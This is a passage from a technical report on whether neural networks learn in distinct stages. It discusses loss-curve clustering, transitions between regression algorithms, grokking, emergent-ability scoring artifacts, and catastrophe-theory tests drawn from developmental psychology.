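They first tried this on a small transformer that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the answer's digits by position, but it did not separate digits that needed a carry from those that didn't. At most 51% of the digits in a cluster involved carries, and with random digits a carry reaches the tens or hundreds place a little under half the time. POLCA produced a cluster in which 97% of the digits involved carries.

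The next table compares several versions of the method. A "late breakthrough" is one after step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened.

| What they clustered | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss changes credited to individual parameters | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Projected loss, random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
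| Projected loss, high-curvature directions from shuffled checkpoints | 85.6% | 30.4% |
| Projected loss, standard POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

They then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, using 12,600 tokens and 30 directions. They kept 26, and 22 of those had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases in apposition, and its projected loss moved opposite to that of a cluster of similar phrases, such as items in lists.

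### Could the method have created the breakthroughs?

Clustering can find groups in data that have none. The arithmetic test is a useful check because the researchers knew which digits involved a carry and did not tell the program. They required at least 150 tokens in a cluster, and a random group that large would rarely contain more than 60% carries. The 97% figure probably overstates the method's performance a little, since they chose clustering settings that worked well on this task and reported the best cluster. But the method clearly found a real pattern related to carrying.

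The English clusters are less convincing. An automatic tagger labelled the parts of speech, and a cluster qualified if one or two tags accounted for 70% of its examples at a given position. The researchers then refined the labels by reading the ten most typical examples. They don't report how often random groups of tokens would qualify.

It is harder to show that the breakthroughs are sudden. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and every curve, however gradual, has such a point. (As printed, their formula finds where a falling loss levels off, not where it starts to fall, though they may have reversed the sign in practice.) The random directions are a useful control because they show that clustering alone doesn't produce many late breakthroughs. High-curvature directions do produce them, but there are two possible reasons.

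These directions may correspond to skills that the network learns suddenly, or dividing up the loss may itself create the bursts. Someone who walks round a circular track at a steady pace moves north quickly at some moments and not at all at others. Similarly, the loss may fall steadily while the parameters gradually change direction. POLCA would then attribute the fall first to one direction and later to another, and each projected loss would trace an S-shaped curve without any sudden learning. Random directions would hide this effect too, because each is almost at right angles to the path throughout.

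The ordinary loss on the carry digits was smoother than the projected loss. Kangaslahti and colleagues interpret this as one breakthrough hidden among others, which is possible, but POLCA might also show late breakthroughs when learning is gradual. They could test this by applying POLCA to a network that is known to learn gradually. They report neither this control nor repeated runs with other seeds.

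### What the view predicts

The three views predict different results when a researcher divides the test data into small groups and measures the model's performance on each at closely spaced checkpoints. If training has general stages, performance on many groups should change near the same few boundaries. If change is continuous, performance on each group should improve gradually, however finely the researcher divides the data. If training is many small transitions, performance on the groups should improve sharply but at scattered times, including times that no segmentation marks as a boundary.

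LM5, the long last period of training in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, is a good place to look for many small transitions, because the loss kept falling for no identified reason. Such transitions would explain the fall, but so would slow improvement in everything the model already did.

Researchers would have to choose the groups of tokens before looking at the loss curves. Otherwise, a supporter of small transitions could respond to every gradual curve by dividing the group again, until only single tokens remained and noise produced the jumps. Averaging over several seeds would help separate noise from learning, but researchers would have to align the runs first, because averaging sharp drops that occur at slightly different steps would also produce a gradual curve.

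The first and third views could both be partly right. Some transitions are large enough to show in the overall loss, such as the one in which BERT, an early language model, acquires syntax. If a run had a few transitions of that size and thousands of tiny ones, with little in between, researchers could naturally call the large ones stage boundaries. If transitions came in every size, the number of stages would depend on how large researchers decided a transition must be to count.

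## Whether change at a boundary is qualitative

Flavell's criterion of qualitative change requires a network to do the task with a different algorithm after the transition. A transition that only increases an existing ability does not meet the criterion, however large the increase. Two kinds of evidence can show that the algorithm has changed.

One kind of evidence that a network has changed its algorithm is the pattern of its errors. Suppose that one network has memorised a table of sums and another has learned to add. Both answer every sum in the table correctly, but only the second can answer sums outside it. Inputs on which two algorithms give different answers are *diagnostic*, and a change of algorithm should change the errors on them in a predictable way. The other kind of evidence is internal. If the algorithm has changed, different parts of the network should be producing the answers,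 and disabling a part that was essential before the boundary should matter much less after it.

Neither a change in errors nor a change in components is enough alone to show that a change is qualitative. Errors can change because the same mechanism has become more accurate, and components can change while the network still computes the same thing. The step from bigram prediction to induction heads is a good candidate because it involves both new behaviour and new parts. None of the researchers discussed below set out to test Flavell's criterion, so the judgements about whether their results meet it are this report's.

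### From one regression method to another

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes the clearest case of a network approaching one identifiable solution and later moving to another. The networks had the same kind of task as the regression model of Hoogland and colleagues, but most of them trained on a fixed set of between 1 and 32,768 rules, which they could memorise.

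There are two good ways to do this task. *Ridge regression* fits a rule to the examples and shrinks its weights towards zero, which guards against noise. If X contains the earlier inputs, Y the earlier answers, and σ² is the variance of the noise, the estimated rule is

(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix. Ridge doesn't use the list of training rules, so it works equally well on new ones.

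The other method is *dMMSE*, short for discrete minimum mean squared error. It checks every rule wᵢ on the training list against the examples, adds up that rule's squared errors Eᵢ, and takes a weighted average of the rules:

Σ wᵢ e^(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σ e^(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

Rules that fit the examples badly get almost no weight. On the training rules, no method has a lower expected loss than dMMSE.

A version with a single weight shows how ridge and dMMSE differ. Suppose the training list contains only the weights +1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.125 as in the experiment, and the network has seen one example, with input 1 and answer 0.6. Ridge estimates the weight at 0.53, and dMMSE at 1.00. If the true weight is 1 and noise lowered the answer, dMMSE is already right. If the true weight is 0.6, dMMSE is wrong, and more examples don't correct it. After 15 such examples, its estimate is still 1.00, while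 ridge's is 0.595. Sequences that follow rules outside the training list can therefore show whether the network is behaving like ridge or dMMSE.

Carroll and colleagues measured closeness to the two methods in three ways. They measured the distance between the network's predictions and those of each method on the same inputs. They also measured the loss on sequences with new rules, which should be low for a network that resembles ridge and higher for one that resembles dMMSE. Finally, they represented every checkpoint of every run by its 8,192 predictions on a fixed set of sequences and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The second direction matched the difference between ridge and dMMSE, although neither method's predictions were part of the analysis.

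The outcome depended on the number of rules:

| Rules in the training set | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Very few | Straight to dMMSE |
| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge, then to dMMSE |
| 182 or 256 | Ends somewhere between the two |
| 362 or more | Towards ridge, where it stays |

In the second group, the loss on new rules fell towards ridge's level, then rose again as the networks specialised. The rise began at about step 2,600 with 16 rules and about step 14,700 with 128 rules, out of 150,000 steps. These networks got worse at new rules while still improving at the old ones, which is hard to explain by a single mechanism getting stronger.

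As Carroll and colleagues warn, principal component analysis can produce turning points even from random drift. They trust the ones they found only because the loss on new rules changed direction at the same time. They used one random seed, but three other network sizes behaved similarly.

The case lacks evidence from inside the networks that their method changes. Carroll and colleagues didn't look for the parts of the network that carry out either method, and they say it is unclear whether the networks follow the methods faithfully on all inputs. They did estimate the LLC, which they expected to rise as the networks moved from a simple solution to a more complex one. It rose sharply near the turning point in some runs, but the rise was weaker or absent in runs with more rules. Even a clear rise would not show that the networks had changed methods.

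The change from ridge to dMMSE may also not be qualitative. As the list of rules grows, dMMSE's estimate approaches ridge's, so ridge is in effect dMMSE with an infinite list. A network could therefore move from ridge to dMMSE without changing its algorithm, by gradually narrowing a broad range of possible rules down to the ones on its list. A network that instead fitted the examples directly at first and later looked up stored rules would have changed in kind. The two networks could make much the same predictions, so telling them apart would require studying their internal parts.

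### A switch or a slide?

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied the same passage in linear regression and two other tasks. They compared each transformer's predictions h with those of a generalising predictor G (ridge, in the regression task) and a memorising predictor M (dMMSE). Their measure of *relative distance* is

½ · [1 + (d(h,G) − d(h,M)) / d(G,M)]

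where d is the distance between two sets of predictions. It is 0 for a network that matches G and 1 for a network that matches M. A value of ½ means that the network is equally far from both, so it could be halfway between them or a long way from either.

To find out which, Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the transformer's predictions as a weighted average, p·M + (1 − p)·G. The weight p is an S-shaped function of the log-odds in favour of memorising, which have the form

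a·N^(1−α) − c

where N is the number of training steps. The factor a depends on how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is, and c on how much more complex that predictor is, which they estimated by compressing the code and data for each predictor. The constant α, between 0 and 1 here, makes evidence accumulate more slowly as training continues. Early in training c dominates and the transformer generalises, but if training lasts long enough the first term overtakes it.

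After fitting only three numbers in each setting, they explained on average 97% of the variance in the regression transformers' predictions. The predicted weights also correlated at 0.99 with the relative distances. The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because in most conditions the transformer was close to one of the two predictors. But together the two results suggest that the transition is gradual, and that during it the network's predictions mix both methods in changing proportions.

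How gradual the slide looks depends on the difference in complexity. The log-odds must rise from −2.2 to +2.2 for the weight to go from 10% to 90%. If α is ½ and c is 10, this takes training from some step to one about 2.4 times as late. If c is 100, the second step is only 9% later than the first, and a researcher with widely spaced checkpoints would see a switch. (These values are only illustrative.)

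A sliding mixture doesn't rule out a change in kind. Two mechanisms might operate side by side while one gradually takes over, so that the network ends up using a different algorithm from the one it started with. Or a single mechanism might pass through intermediate forms. The weighted average fits both possibilities, but a researcher could try to tell them apart by disabling parts of the network halfway through. If there are two mechanisms, it should be possible to remove one and leave a network that behaves like the other.

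Training looks more like a series of switches in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), where a transformer learned to predict sequences from a set of Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the chance of the next state depends only on the current one. The network could use four strategies, since it could either recognise the training chains or work from the sequence alone, and in each case could use the frequencies of single states or of pairs. The training loss plateaued near the losses of some of these strategies. A network that stays near one strategy for a while and then switches to another is closer to the psychologist's idea of a stage. However, with many chains the two single-state strategies make nearly the same predictions, so the network's outputs resembled both.

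### A new algorithm that grows before the jump

The internal evidence is much better for grokking, the delayed generalisation that Hu and colleagues also studied. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers do modular addition by turning it into rotation.

A clock works on the same principle. Adding 9 and 5 modulo 12 means turning the hand 270 degrees for the 9 and another 150 degrees for the 5. The total of 420 degrees is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the hand points to 2. A full turn leaves the hand where it was, just as dropping a multiple of 12 leaves the answer unchanged. Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the network's weights and activations, and confirmed it by removing the corresponding components and observing the effect.

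This case passes both halves of the test because the network starts to answer new sums correctly, and identifiable parts of it carry out an algorithm that can compute them.

The new algorithm develops before accuracy on new sums jumps. Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the algorithm to construct *progress measures*, which track its development even while accuracy on new sums remains poor. They divided training into three phases: memorisation, formation of the circuit for rotation, and cleanup, when the network removes its memorised answers. The rotation mechanism grew gradually during the second phase.

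So the network changed in kind without a sudden change in its mechanisms, and for a long time it contained both the old algorithm and the new one. A boundary based on accuracy would mark the end of this process. It is less clear how often language models develop this way, because these networks were small and learned a single task with a compact exact solution.

### How the effect of one example on another changes

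For most abilities, nobody has a full description of the algorithm. It might be easier to find out which inputs the old and new solutions treat differently. One way to do this is to use Lee and colleagues' prediction about influence, described earlier for a linear network.

In their Bayesian version, the influence of one training example on another depends on how the losses on the two examples vary together across the posterior. Suppose that the posterior is divided between two solutions, with a share π on one and 1 − π on the other. Besides the influence within each solution, there is then an additional term of size

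π(1 − π) · Δᵢ · Δⱼ

where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the differences between the two solutions in average loss on examples i and j. The term is largest when the posterior is evenly divided, and nearly disappears when one solution dominates. If the new solution is better on both examples, the term makes each helpful to the other. If it is better on one and worse on the other, the term makes them harmful to each other. A peak in influence should therefore pick out the examples on which the solutions differ most, which are the diagnostic ones.

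Lee and colleagues looked for these patterns in Pythia-14M. Influence among tokens that complete a repeated pattern strengthened from about step 128 to about step 30,000, then weakened. At first, learning opening brackets and similar delimiters helped the model learn closing ones, and vice versa, but the effect soon reversed. One explanation is that the model first learned what the two kinds have in common and then had to learn to distinguish them.

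The public checkpoints were too far apart to show in detail how induction heads form, so Lee and colleagues retrained the model and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on sequences of random tokens followed by an exact repetition. Influence between the repeated parts of different sequences rose suddenly as the induction heads formed, but influence involving the unrepeated parts did not.

They also found that the effect of extra training on induction tokens depends on when it happens. In a 3-million-parameter transformer, they multiplied the weight of these tokens in the loss by four during a single window of 500 steps. Windows starting at step 4,000 or 5,000 made induction heads form as early as step 5,000, compared with about step 7,000 in the untreated run. Very early windows delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming.

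These results show that the network's response to data changes during training, but not that its algorithm changes. Influence also changed sign in the deep linear network, where only the strengths of the modes change. The formula above is also limited as an explanation because it assumes a posterior that covers both solutions, whereas the sampling program stays close to a single checkpoint and may never reach the other solution. Influence is probably more useful for choosing diagnostic inputs than for deciding whether the change was qualitative.

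### Jumps that come from the scoring

Many claims of qualitative change begin with a graph that shows a model going from failing a task to succeeding. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) showed that the way a task is scored can produce such a graph. The paper criticised the claim that large language models have *emergent abilities*, which are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly and unpredictably in larger ones.

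Suppose that a task has a ten-token answer and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

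Accuracy per token rises in equal steps, but the steps in the exact-match score get larger as it rises from 0.11 to 0.60, and the last is almost three times as large as the first. Multiple-choice scores can change even more abruptly, since a small rise in the probability of the right option moves the score from 0 to 1 when that option overtakes the others.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic with models of the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sudden improvement became gradual. With more test questions, even the smaller models turned out to score above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, relied on exact-match or multiple-choice grading.

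Schaeffer and colleagues' graphs compare finished models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one training run. The arithmetic applies to both because it doesn't depend on why p rises. But smooth improvement with size doesn't show that accuracy per token also rises smoothly during training. The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent, which they acknowledge is false. If learning to carry corrects several digits at once, accuracy per token may itself jump.

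The objection rules out suddenness as evidence of a qualitative change, but it does not show that no qualitative change took place. Accuracy per digit could rise smoothly from 0.80 to 0.95 because a network was learning a new procedure for carrying, one column at a time. Its errors would then be concentrated in the digits that need a carry, but the average would hide this pattern.

### Replies to the objection

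The reply most relevant to training is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), because it uses intermediate checkpoints. It plots scores on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions, against the model's pre-training loss. Accuracy began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain value. The same was true of two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which is based on the squared errors of the predicted probabilities. Grading answers as right or wrong therefore can't fully explain the delayed improvement.

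The choice of continuous measure also affects the shape of the curve. If the log-odds of the correct option rise steadily from a very low value, its probability stays near zero, climbs, and then levels off. A bend in the probability curve could come from the scale, as a bend in an exact-match curve can.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English, remains discontinuous under other metrics. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence, which divides the range of performance by a typical step between models. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of only 8.5, which is below the threshold, although the last step looks like a jump.

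*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) accepts the arithmetic but argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, so there is a case for using exact match to measure the ability to add. Exact match is therefore a fair measure of usefulness, but a network can go from useless to useful by making the same kind of error less often.

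Other researchers have looked for jumps that remain when the metric is changed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that runs with different seeds still fall into separate groups under a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a genuine reorganisation. This interpretation goes further than the evidence, since related properties of a model's language could change together without a new mechanism.

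*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed emergent ability persists when the metric, prompt or subset of the data changes, and whether a mechanism underlies it. The check for a mechanism matters most for deciding whether a change is qualitative. In the regression transformers, researchers could do this by finding the parts that store the training rules and disabling them at checkpoints before and after the turning point. If this left ridge-like predictions intact at the early checkpoints but disrupted dMMSE-like predictions at the late ones, the evidence for a change of algorithm would be almost as strong as it is for grokking.

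## Whether change at a boundary is abrupt

In Nanda and colleagues' grokking networks, one algorithm gradually replaced another, so a change of kind need not be sudden. Suddenness needs separate evidence. A steep curve is weak evidence because the same change can look sudden or gradual depending on how a researcher scales the time axis, how often they save checkpoints, and whether they average over runs. Even a change that looks sudden on every graph may be a fast part of a continuous process rather than a jump from one stable state to another.

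### How plotting, sampling and averaging shape a curve

An ordinary axis makes early changes look abrupt, and a logarithmic axis does the same for late ones. On a graph of steps 10 to 100,000, a change that lasts from step 100 to step 1,000 takes up less than 1% of an ordinary axis but a quarter of a logarithmic one. A change from step 50,000 to step 100,000 takes up half of the ordinary axis but less than 8% of the logarithmic one. Similarly, Hoogland and colleagues' last stage fills two thirds of the steps in their run, but only about a sixth of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 100. A change looks steep on both axes if it is short compared with the step at which it happens, such as a rise that takes 100 steps around step 10,000.

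Widely spaced checkpoints can hide both how fast an ability develops and whether it comes and goes before it settles. An infant, for example, may stand up on Monday but be unable to on Tuesday. Suppose a network's chance of passing a test rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps, and the result of each test is independent of the others. A researcher who tests it every 100 steps will see it switch between passing and failing about 33 times. A researcher who tests it only at the beginning, middle and end will see a single switch from failing to passing, whatever the middle result.

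Averaging over runs usually has the opposite effect, because it blurs sharp changes that happen at different steps. Psychologists know this problem from conditioning experiments, in which individual animals often start responding quite suddenly while the group average rises smoothly.

Aligning the runs before averaging them can restore the sharpness, but aligning them at each run's largest rise would produce a step even from pure noise, because every noisy curve has a largest rise. It would be safer to use half of the test questions to find when each run improves and the other half to draw the curve.

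### The cusp model

These precautions help establish how fast a change was. Van der Maas and Molenaar argued that speed alone doesn't show that a change is a jump, because a rapid acceleration can look the same in noisy data. They count a change as a jump only if a small, continuous change in its causes produces a large change in behaviour. They model such jumps with the *cusp*, from catastrophe theory, which René Thom developed to classify discontinuities in smooth systems.

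The cusp has one measure of behaviour, Z, and two causes, or *control variables*. The normal variable X pushes the behaviour up or down. The splitting variable Y determines whether two different behaviours can be stable under the same conditions. The system behaves like a ball that rolls to a low point of the curve

V = Z⁴/4 − YZ²/2 − XZ

and it can rest only where the slope of that curve is zero:

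Z³ − YZ − X = 0

If Y is −3, this equation has one solution for every X, and raising X from −2 to 2 moves Z smoothly from about −0.6 to 0.6. If Y is 3, there are two stable solutions when X is between −2 and 2, with an unstable one between them. If X starts below −2 and slowly rises, Z rises gradually from −2 to −1 as X goes from −2 to 2. The low solution then disappears and Z jumps to 2. If X then falls, Z stays on the upper solution until X reaches −2, rather than jumping back when X passes 2.

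This dependence on direction is *hysteresis*. Van der Maas and Molenaar illustrate it with the mathematician Christopher Zeeman's model of a dog that is both afraid and angry. A frightened dog has to become very angry before it attacks, but once it starts, it keeps attacking even as its anger fades.

The physicist Robert Gilmore derived eight catastrophe flags from the mathematics, and van der Maas and Molenaar matched them to methods in developmental psychology. Van der Maas and Molenaar wrote about children, so the last column of the table below is an adaptation they might not accept. It assumes that a researcher controls a training condition, such as the share of data from one source, and lets the network settle after each change.

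| Flag | Meaning in the cusp model | Possible sign in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Bimodality | Two behaviours are stable under the same conditions | Runs with identical settings score near one of two values |
| Inaccessibility | The behaviour between them is unstable | Almost no run settles at a score in between |
| Sudden jump | A small change in a cause has a large effect | Moving the data share by one percentage point changes the network's method |
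| Hysteresis | The jumps up and down happen at different values of the cause | The network switches at a share of 60% on the way up and 40% on the way down |
| Divergence | Paths that start almost together end far apart | Two nearly identical copies of a checkpoint develop different methods |
| Divergence of linear response | Small disturbances have larger effects near a jump | The same small change to the parameters alters the outputs more and more |
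| Critical slowing down | Recovery from a disturbance takes longer near a jump | The network needs more and more steps to regain its earlier loss |
| Anomalous variance | Behaviour fluctuates more near a jump | Scores vary more between neighbouring checkpoints |

The first five flags appear while two behaviours are stable. The last three can appear earlier, so they might serve as warnings. In the example above, if the ball's speed is proportional to the slope, a small disturbance takes about 17 times as long to fade when X is 1.99 as when X is 0.

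Van der Maas and Molenaar expect a genuine transition to show all the flags except perhaps hysteresis. Hysteresis occurs if a system stays in its current state until that state disappears. If the system instead always moves to whichever state is lowest, which they call the Maxwell convention, it jumps at the same point in both directions. Real systems can fall anywhere between these two extremes.

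A Bayesian posterior resembles the Maxwell case because it gives the most weight to the region with the lowest free energy. So the Bayesian transitions that singular learning theory predicts could be real and still show no hysteresis. Training in small steps should be closer to the other extreme.

### Fast growth that would not count

The definition excludes some changes that look much like stages. The psychologist van Geert modelled stage transitions with variants of the logistic equation, the standard equation for growth that speeds up and then levels off. Van der Maas and Molenaar rejected these as models of true transitions because the equations produce acceleration but no catastrophe. Hartelman and Molenaar's *Detection of developmental transitions* likewise uses data from a logistic curve as its example of rapid acceleration without a transition.

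The modes in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks grow according to exactly this equation. A mode with strength *s* eventually settles at *s*, so the final state varies continuously with *s*. By the cusp standard, then, the theory that gives the clearest reason to expect bursts of learning describes accelerations. The plateaus before the bursts aren't stable states either, because the network is always slowly leaving them. Someone who only requires change at a stage boundary to be fast compared with the change around it can still call these changes abrupt.

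A good fit to the cusp would not by itself show that the change is abrupt. Hartelman and Molenaar show that if researchers can rescale the measurements freely, any finite set of data fits a cusp perfectly, even points on a straight line. They also object to comparing the cusp only with a straight line, which represents continuous change poorly. A fair test would also compare it with an S-shaped curve.

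Van der Maas and Molenaar (1995), in *Catastrophe analysis of discontinuous development*, argue that a model with explicit thresholds can describe a jump only because the researcher has put one in. The cusp's surface, by contrast, is smooth everywhere, and the jumps follow from its folded shape. Hidden Markov models are more like threshold models, because their states are separate from the start.

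### Children on the balance scale

The most thorough search for the flags in children used the balance scale task. A child sees a scale with weights on pegs on each side and has to say which side would go down, or whether it would balance. Children who use Rule I compare only the numbers of weights. Children who use Rule II also compare the distances from the centre, but only when the numbers are equal.

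Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, tested children aged six to ten, 314 in one experiment and 302 in another. They looked for five flags, or signs of a phase transition, and reported finding bimodality, inaccessibility, sudden jumps and hysteresis, but not divergence.

*Rule transition on the balance scale task* (Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser, 2007) describes the hysteresis test. Children saw nine pictures in a row, each with two weights on either side. The weights on the left stayed on the first peg, while those on the right moved outward from the second peg to the sixth and then back again. A child who ignores distance answers "balance" throughout. The idea was that a large difference in distance might make a child notice distance and switch rules. A child would show hysteresis by starting to answer correctly when the difference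 reached four pegs and continuing until it had fallen to two.

Only seven of the 314 children showed hysteresis. Another 26 switched to correct answers and didn't switch back, and 11 switched back at the same distance, as the Maxwell convention predicts. In a control test, the weights changed colour from black to white and back while the distance stayed the same. Nine children switched to correct answers, and none showed the other two patterns. The control shows that changing the distance mattered, but it doesn't rule out that children's sensitivity to distance is a matter of degree. Such children would also have no reason to switch back and forth when the distance is constant.

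A follow-up by Jansen and colleagues is more persuasive. Among children using Rule I, 46% moved to Rule II after seeing a series of pictures with increasing distances, compared with 6% after a control series without feedback. Of the 35 children whom the researchers classified as moving from Rule I to Rule II, 29 still used Rule II two weeks later. A brief experience had produced a lasting change, as one would expect if the children had moved to another stable state.

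Jansen and colleagues suspect that the next transition, from Rule II to the more complex Rule III, is gradual. Of 23 children who moved to Rule III, 19 had returned to Rule II after two weeks. So one abrupt boundary is no reason to assume that the next one in the same sequence is abrupt.

### A neural network takes the same test

*On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* (Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar, 1996) looked for transitions in a neural network. (PDP, or "parallel distributed processing", was a common name for neural-network models of the mind.) The psychologist James McClelland had trained a small network on balance scale problems, and its answers seemed to progress through the same rules as children's. Raijmakers and colleagues repeated his simulations and applied tests based on catastrophe theory.

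According to Gobet's *Simulations of Stagewise Development with a Symbolic Architecture*, Raijmakers and colleagues found no evidence of stage transitions in a neural network. They examined the transition from Rule I to Rule II, and the network showed none of the three flags they tested for: bimodality, inaccessibility and sudden jumps. They concluded that networks of this kind could not reproduce the positive results that similar analyses had given for children.

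A second simulation used a discrimination-shift task. The learner first learns which feature to respond to, such as black rather than white, and then the experimenter changes which responses are correct. The network learned as if it were linking particular stimuli to particular responses rather than acquiring a general rule.

Hoogland and colleagues cite this study for the idea that neural networks develop in stages, but the study investigated that idea and got a negative result.

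Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, later gave the network the test that Jansen and van der Maas had given to children. They tested ten networks after each pass through the training data, which gave 560 test sessions. This time the scores were bimodal, with peaks in the same places as the children's. The difference from the 1996 result may come partly from the scoring. They used thresholds to turn each continuous output into one of three answers, and the outputs for similar questions will tend to cross a threshold together.

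The network showed no hysteresis and no lasting jumps. It couldn't have, because Schapiro and McClelland kept its connections fixed during testing, so its answer to one question had no effect on the next. They then added random noise and a simple form of attention. After each answer, the network adjusted how much weight and distance influenced it, in the direction that would have made that answer more definite. They tested 30 of these extended networks, for a total of 1,680 sessions:

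| Pattern in the hysteresis test | Children | Original network | Extended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches back at a smaller distance (hysteresis) | 2.2% | 0% | 2.0% |
| Switches and doesn't switch back (sudden jump) | 8.3% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Switches back at the same distance (Maxwell) | 3.5% | 16.3% | 5.5% |

Schapiro and McClelland conclude that these flags are "perhaps not so indicative of discontinuous change after all". They also point out that many of the children changed gradually. Of those who improved from the score expected under Rule I, 57% moved to a score between Rule I and Rule II, a region that should have been inaccessible if the change were discontinuous. On the other hand, 11 children made a lasting switch only when the distance difference reached four or five pegs. The extended network never made a lasting switch at four pegs, and its scale was too short to test five.

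Part of this disagreement is about what "continuous" describes. Schapiro and McClelland mean that the mechanism works by degrees. Catastrophe theory also assumes a smooth mechanism, but the question there is whether it has two stable states. An attention mechanism that strengthens whatever answer the network has just given could plausibly produce two stable states from smooth parts. A supporter of the cusp model could therefore accept the extended network as an example of a transition. Testing whether it is one would require analysing the network's equilibria rather than counting its patterns of answers.

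The 1996 result for McClelland's network shows that apparent rules can emerge in a network without the flags, but it can't show that a transformer forming induction heads would also lack them. McClelland's network, as Schapiro and McClelland describe it, had 20 inputs, four hidden units and two outputs. Weight and distance each had their own pair of hidden units, so there were only 48 connections to train, not counting any offsets for individual units. The network had no attention heads, and its random starting weights may have been too large to produce the long plateaus that saddle-to-saddle dynamics predicts.

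Jansen and colleagues report that *cascade-correlation* networks of the same period, which add hidden units as they learn, did show rule-like behaviour and signs of qualitative transitions, but as of 2007 nobody had properly tested them for the flags. Even a clear jump would be hard to interpret if it came just after the training program had added a unit, because the change that caused it would itself be discontinuous.

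### Networks that end up in two clusters

Recent work provides strong evidence for one of the flags, bimodality. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using hundreds of seeds at each of several network sizes. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, those that could add the longer numbers and those that mostly couldn't.

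Zhao and colleagues found that the runs formed two clusters whether they measured exact-match accuracy or the highest loss on any token of the answer. The second measure varies continuously, so the clusters were not just a product of strict scoring.

They found a similar pattern in language models with about half a billion parameters. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of a trained model with random values, then continued training on mixtures of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU data, most models scored close to zero because they didn't produce answers in the right format. With 10%, some stayed near zero and others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. For the 10% mixture, a statistical test on the continuous loss rejected the hypothesis that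 its distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001).

This helps to explain some apparent jumps between model sizes. As the addition networks grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average result and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained one network at each size could see a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds. Reusing the same seed at every size doesn't help, because the starting parameters it produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those at another.

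The distribution itself changed suddenly in one case, when successful runs first appeared in networks with three layers, or with two attention heads per layer. But layers and heads come only in whole numbers, so this change doesn't meet van der Maas and Molenaar's requirement that the cause vary continuously. The share of MMLU data is a better candidate for a control variable.

To learn whether a run jumped, researchers have to look at its scores during training, because final scores can be bimodal even if no run jumped. Suppose that half of the runs improve steadily from 0 to 90% over 100,000 steps and the other half never improve. The final scores form two clusters, although every successful run improved gradually. If instead every run jumps at around step 20,000, the final scores form a single cluster.

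Even then, acceleration could produce two clusters. Suppose every run follows a smooth S-shaped curve and takes 1,000 steps to go from 10% to 90% of its final score, but the timing varies evenly over 20,000 steps between seeds. Halfway through that period, only about 5% of runs are between those scores, and the rest form two clusters. Van der Maas and Molenaar acknowledge the same problem with a study of 560 children whose conservation scores were strongly bimodal, which is why they want several flags together.

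The number of clusters can also depend on the scale of measurement, even when that scale is continuous. Hartelman and Molenaar use the transformation y = x + x³, which stretches the scale four times as much at x = −1 and x = 1 as at x = 0. If scores have peaks at −1 and 1 and a dip at 0 that is half as high, the transformation makes the old dip twice as high as the old peaks. Switching from probability to loss is another smooth transformation, so it could create or remove a shallow dip. It could not fill a gap that contained no runs, so inaccessibility is the more robust of the two flags.

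### Testing for a jump in training

Hysteresis would be better evidence, but a single pass through training can't reveal it, because the test requires changing some condition in both directions. The regression transformers of Carroll and colleagues would suit this test because they move between two known methods. A researcher could train one on a mixture of sequences, some with rules from a short list and the rest with new rules, and slowly raise the share from the list before lowering it again. If there are two stable states, the network should switch to the list-based method at one share on the way up and switch back only at a lower share on the way down.

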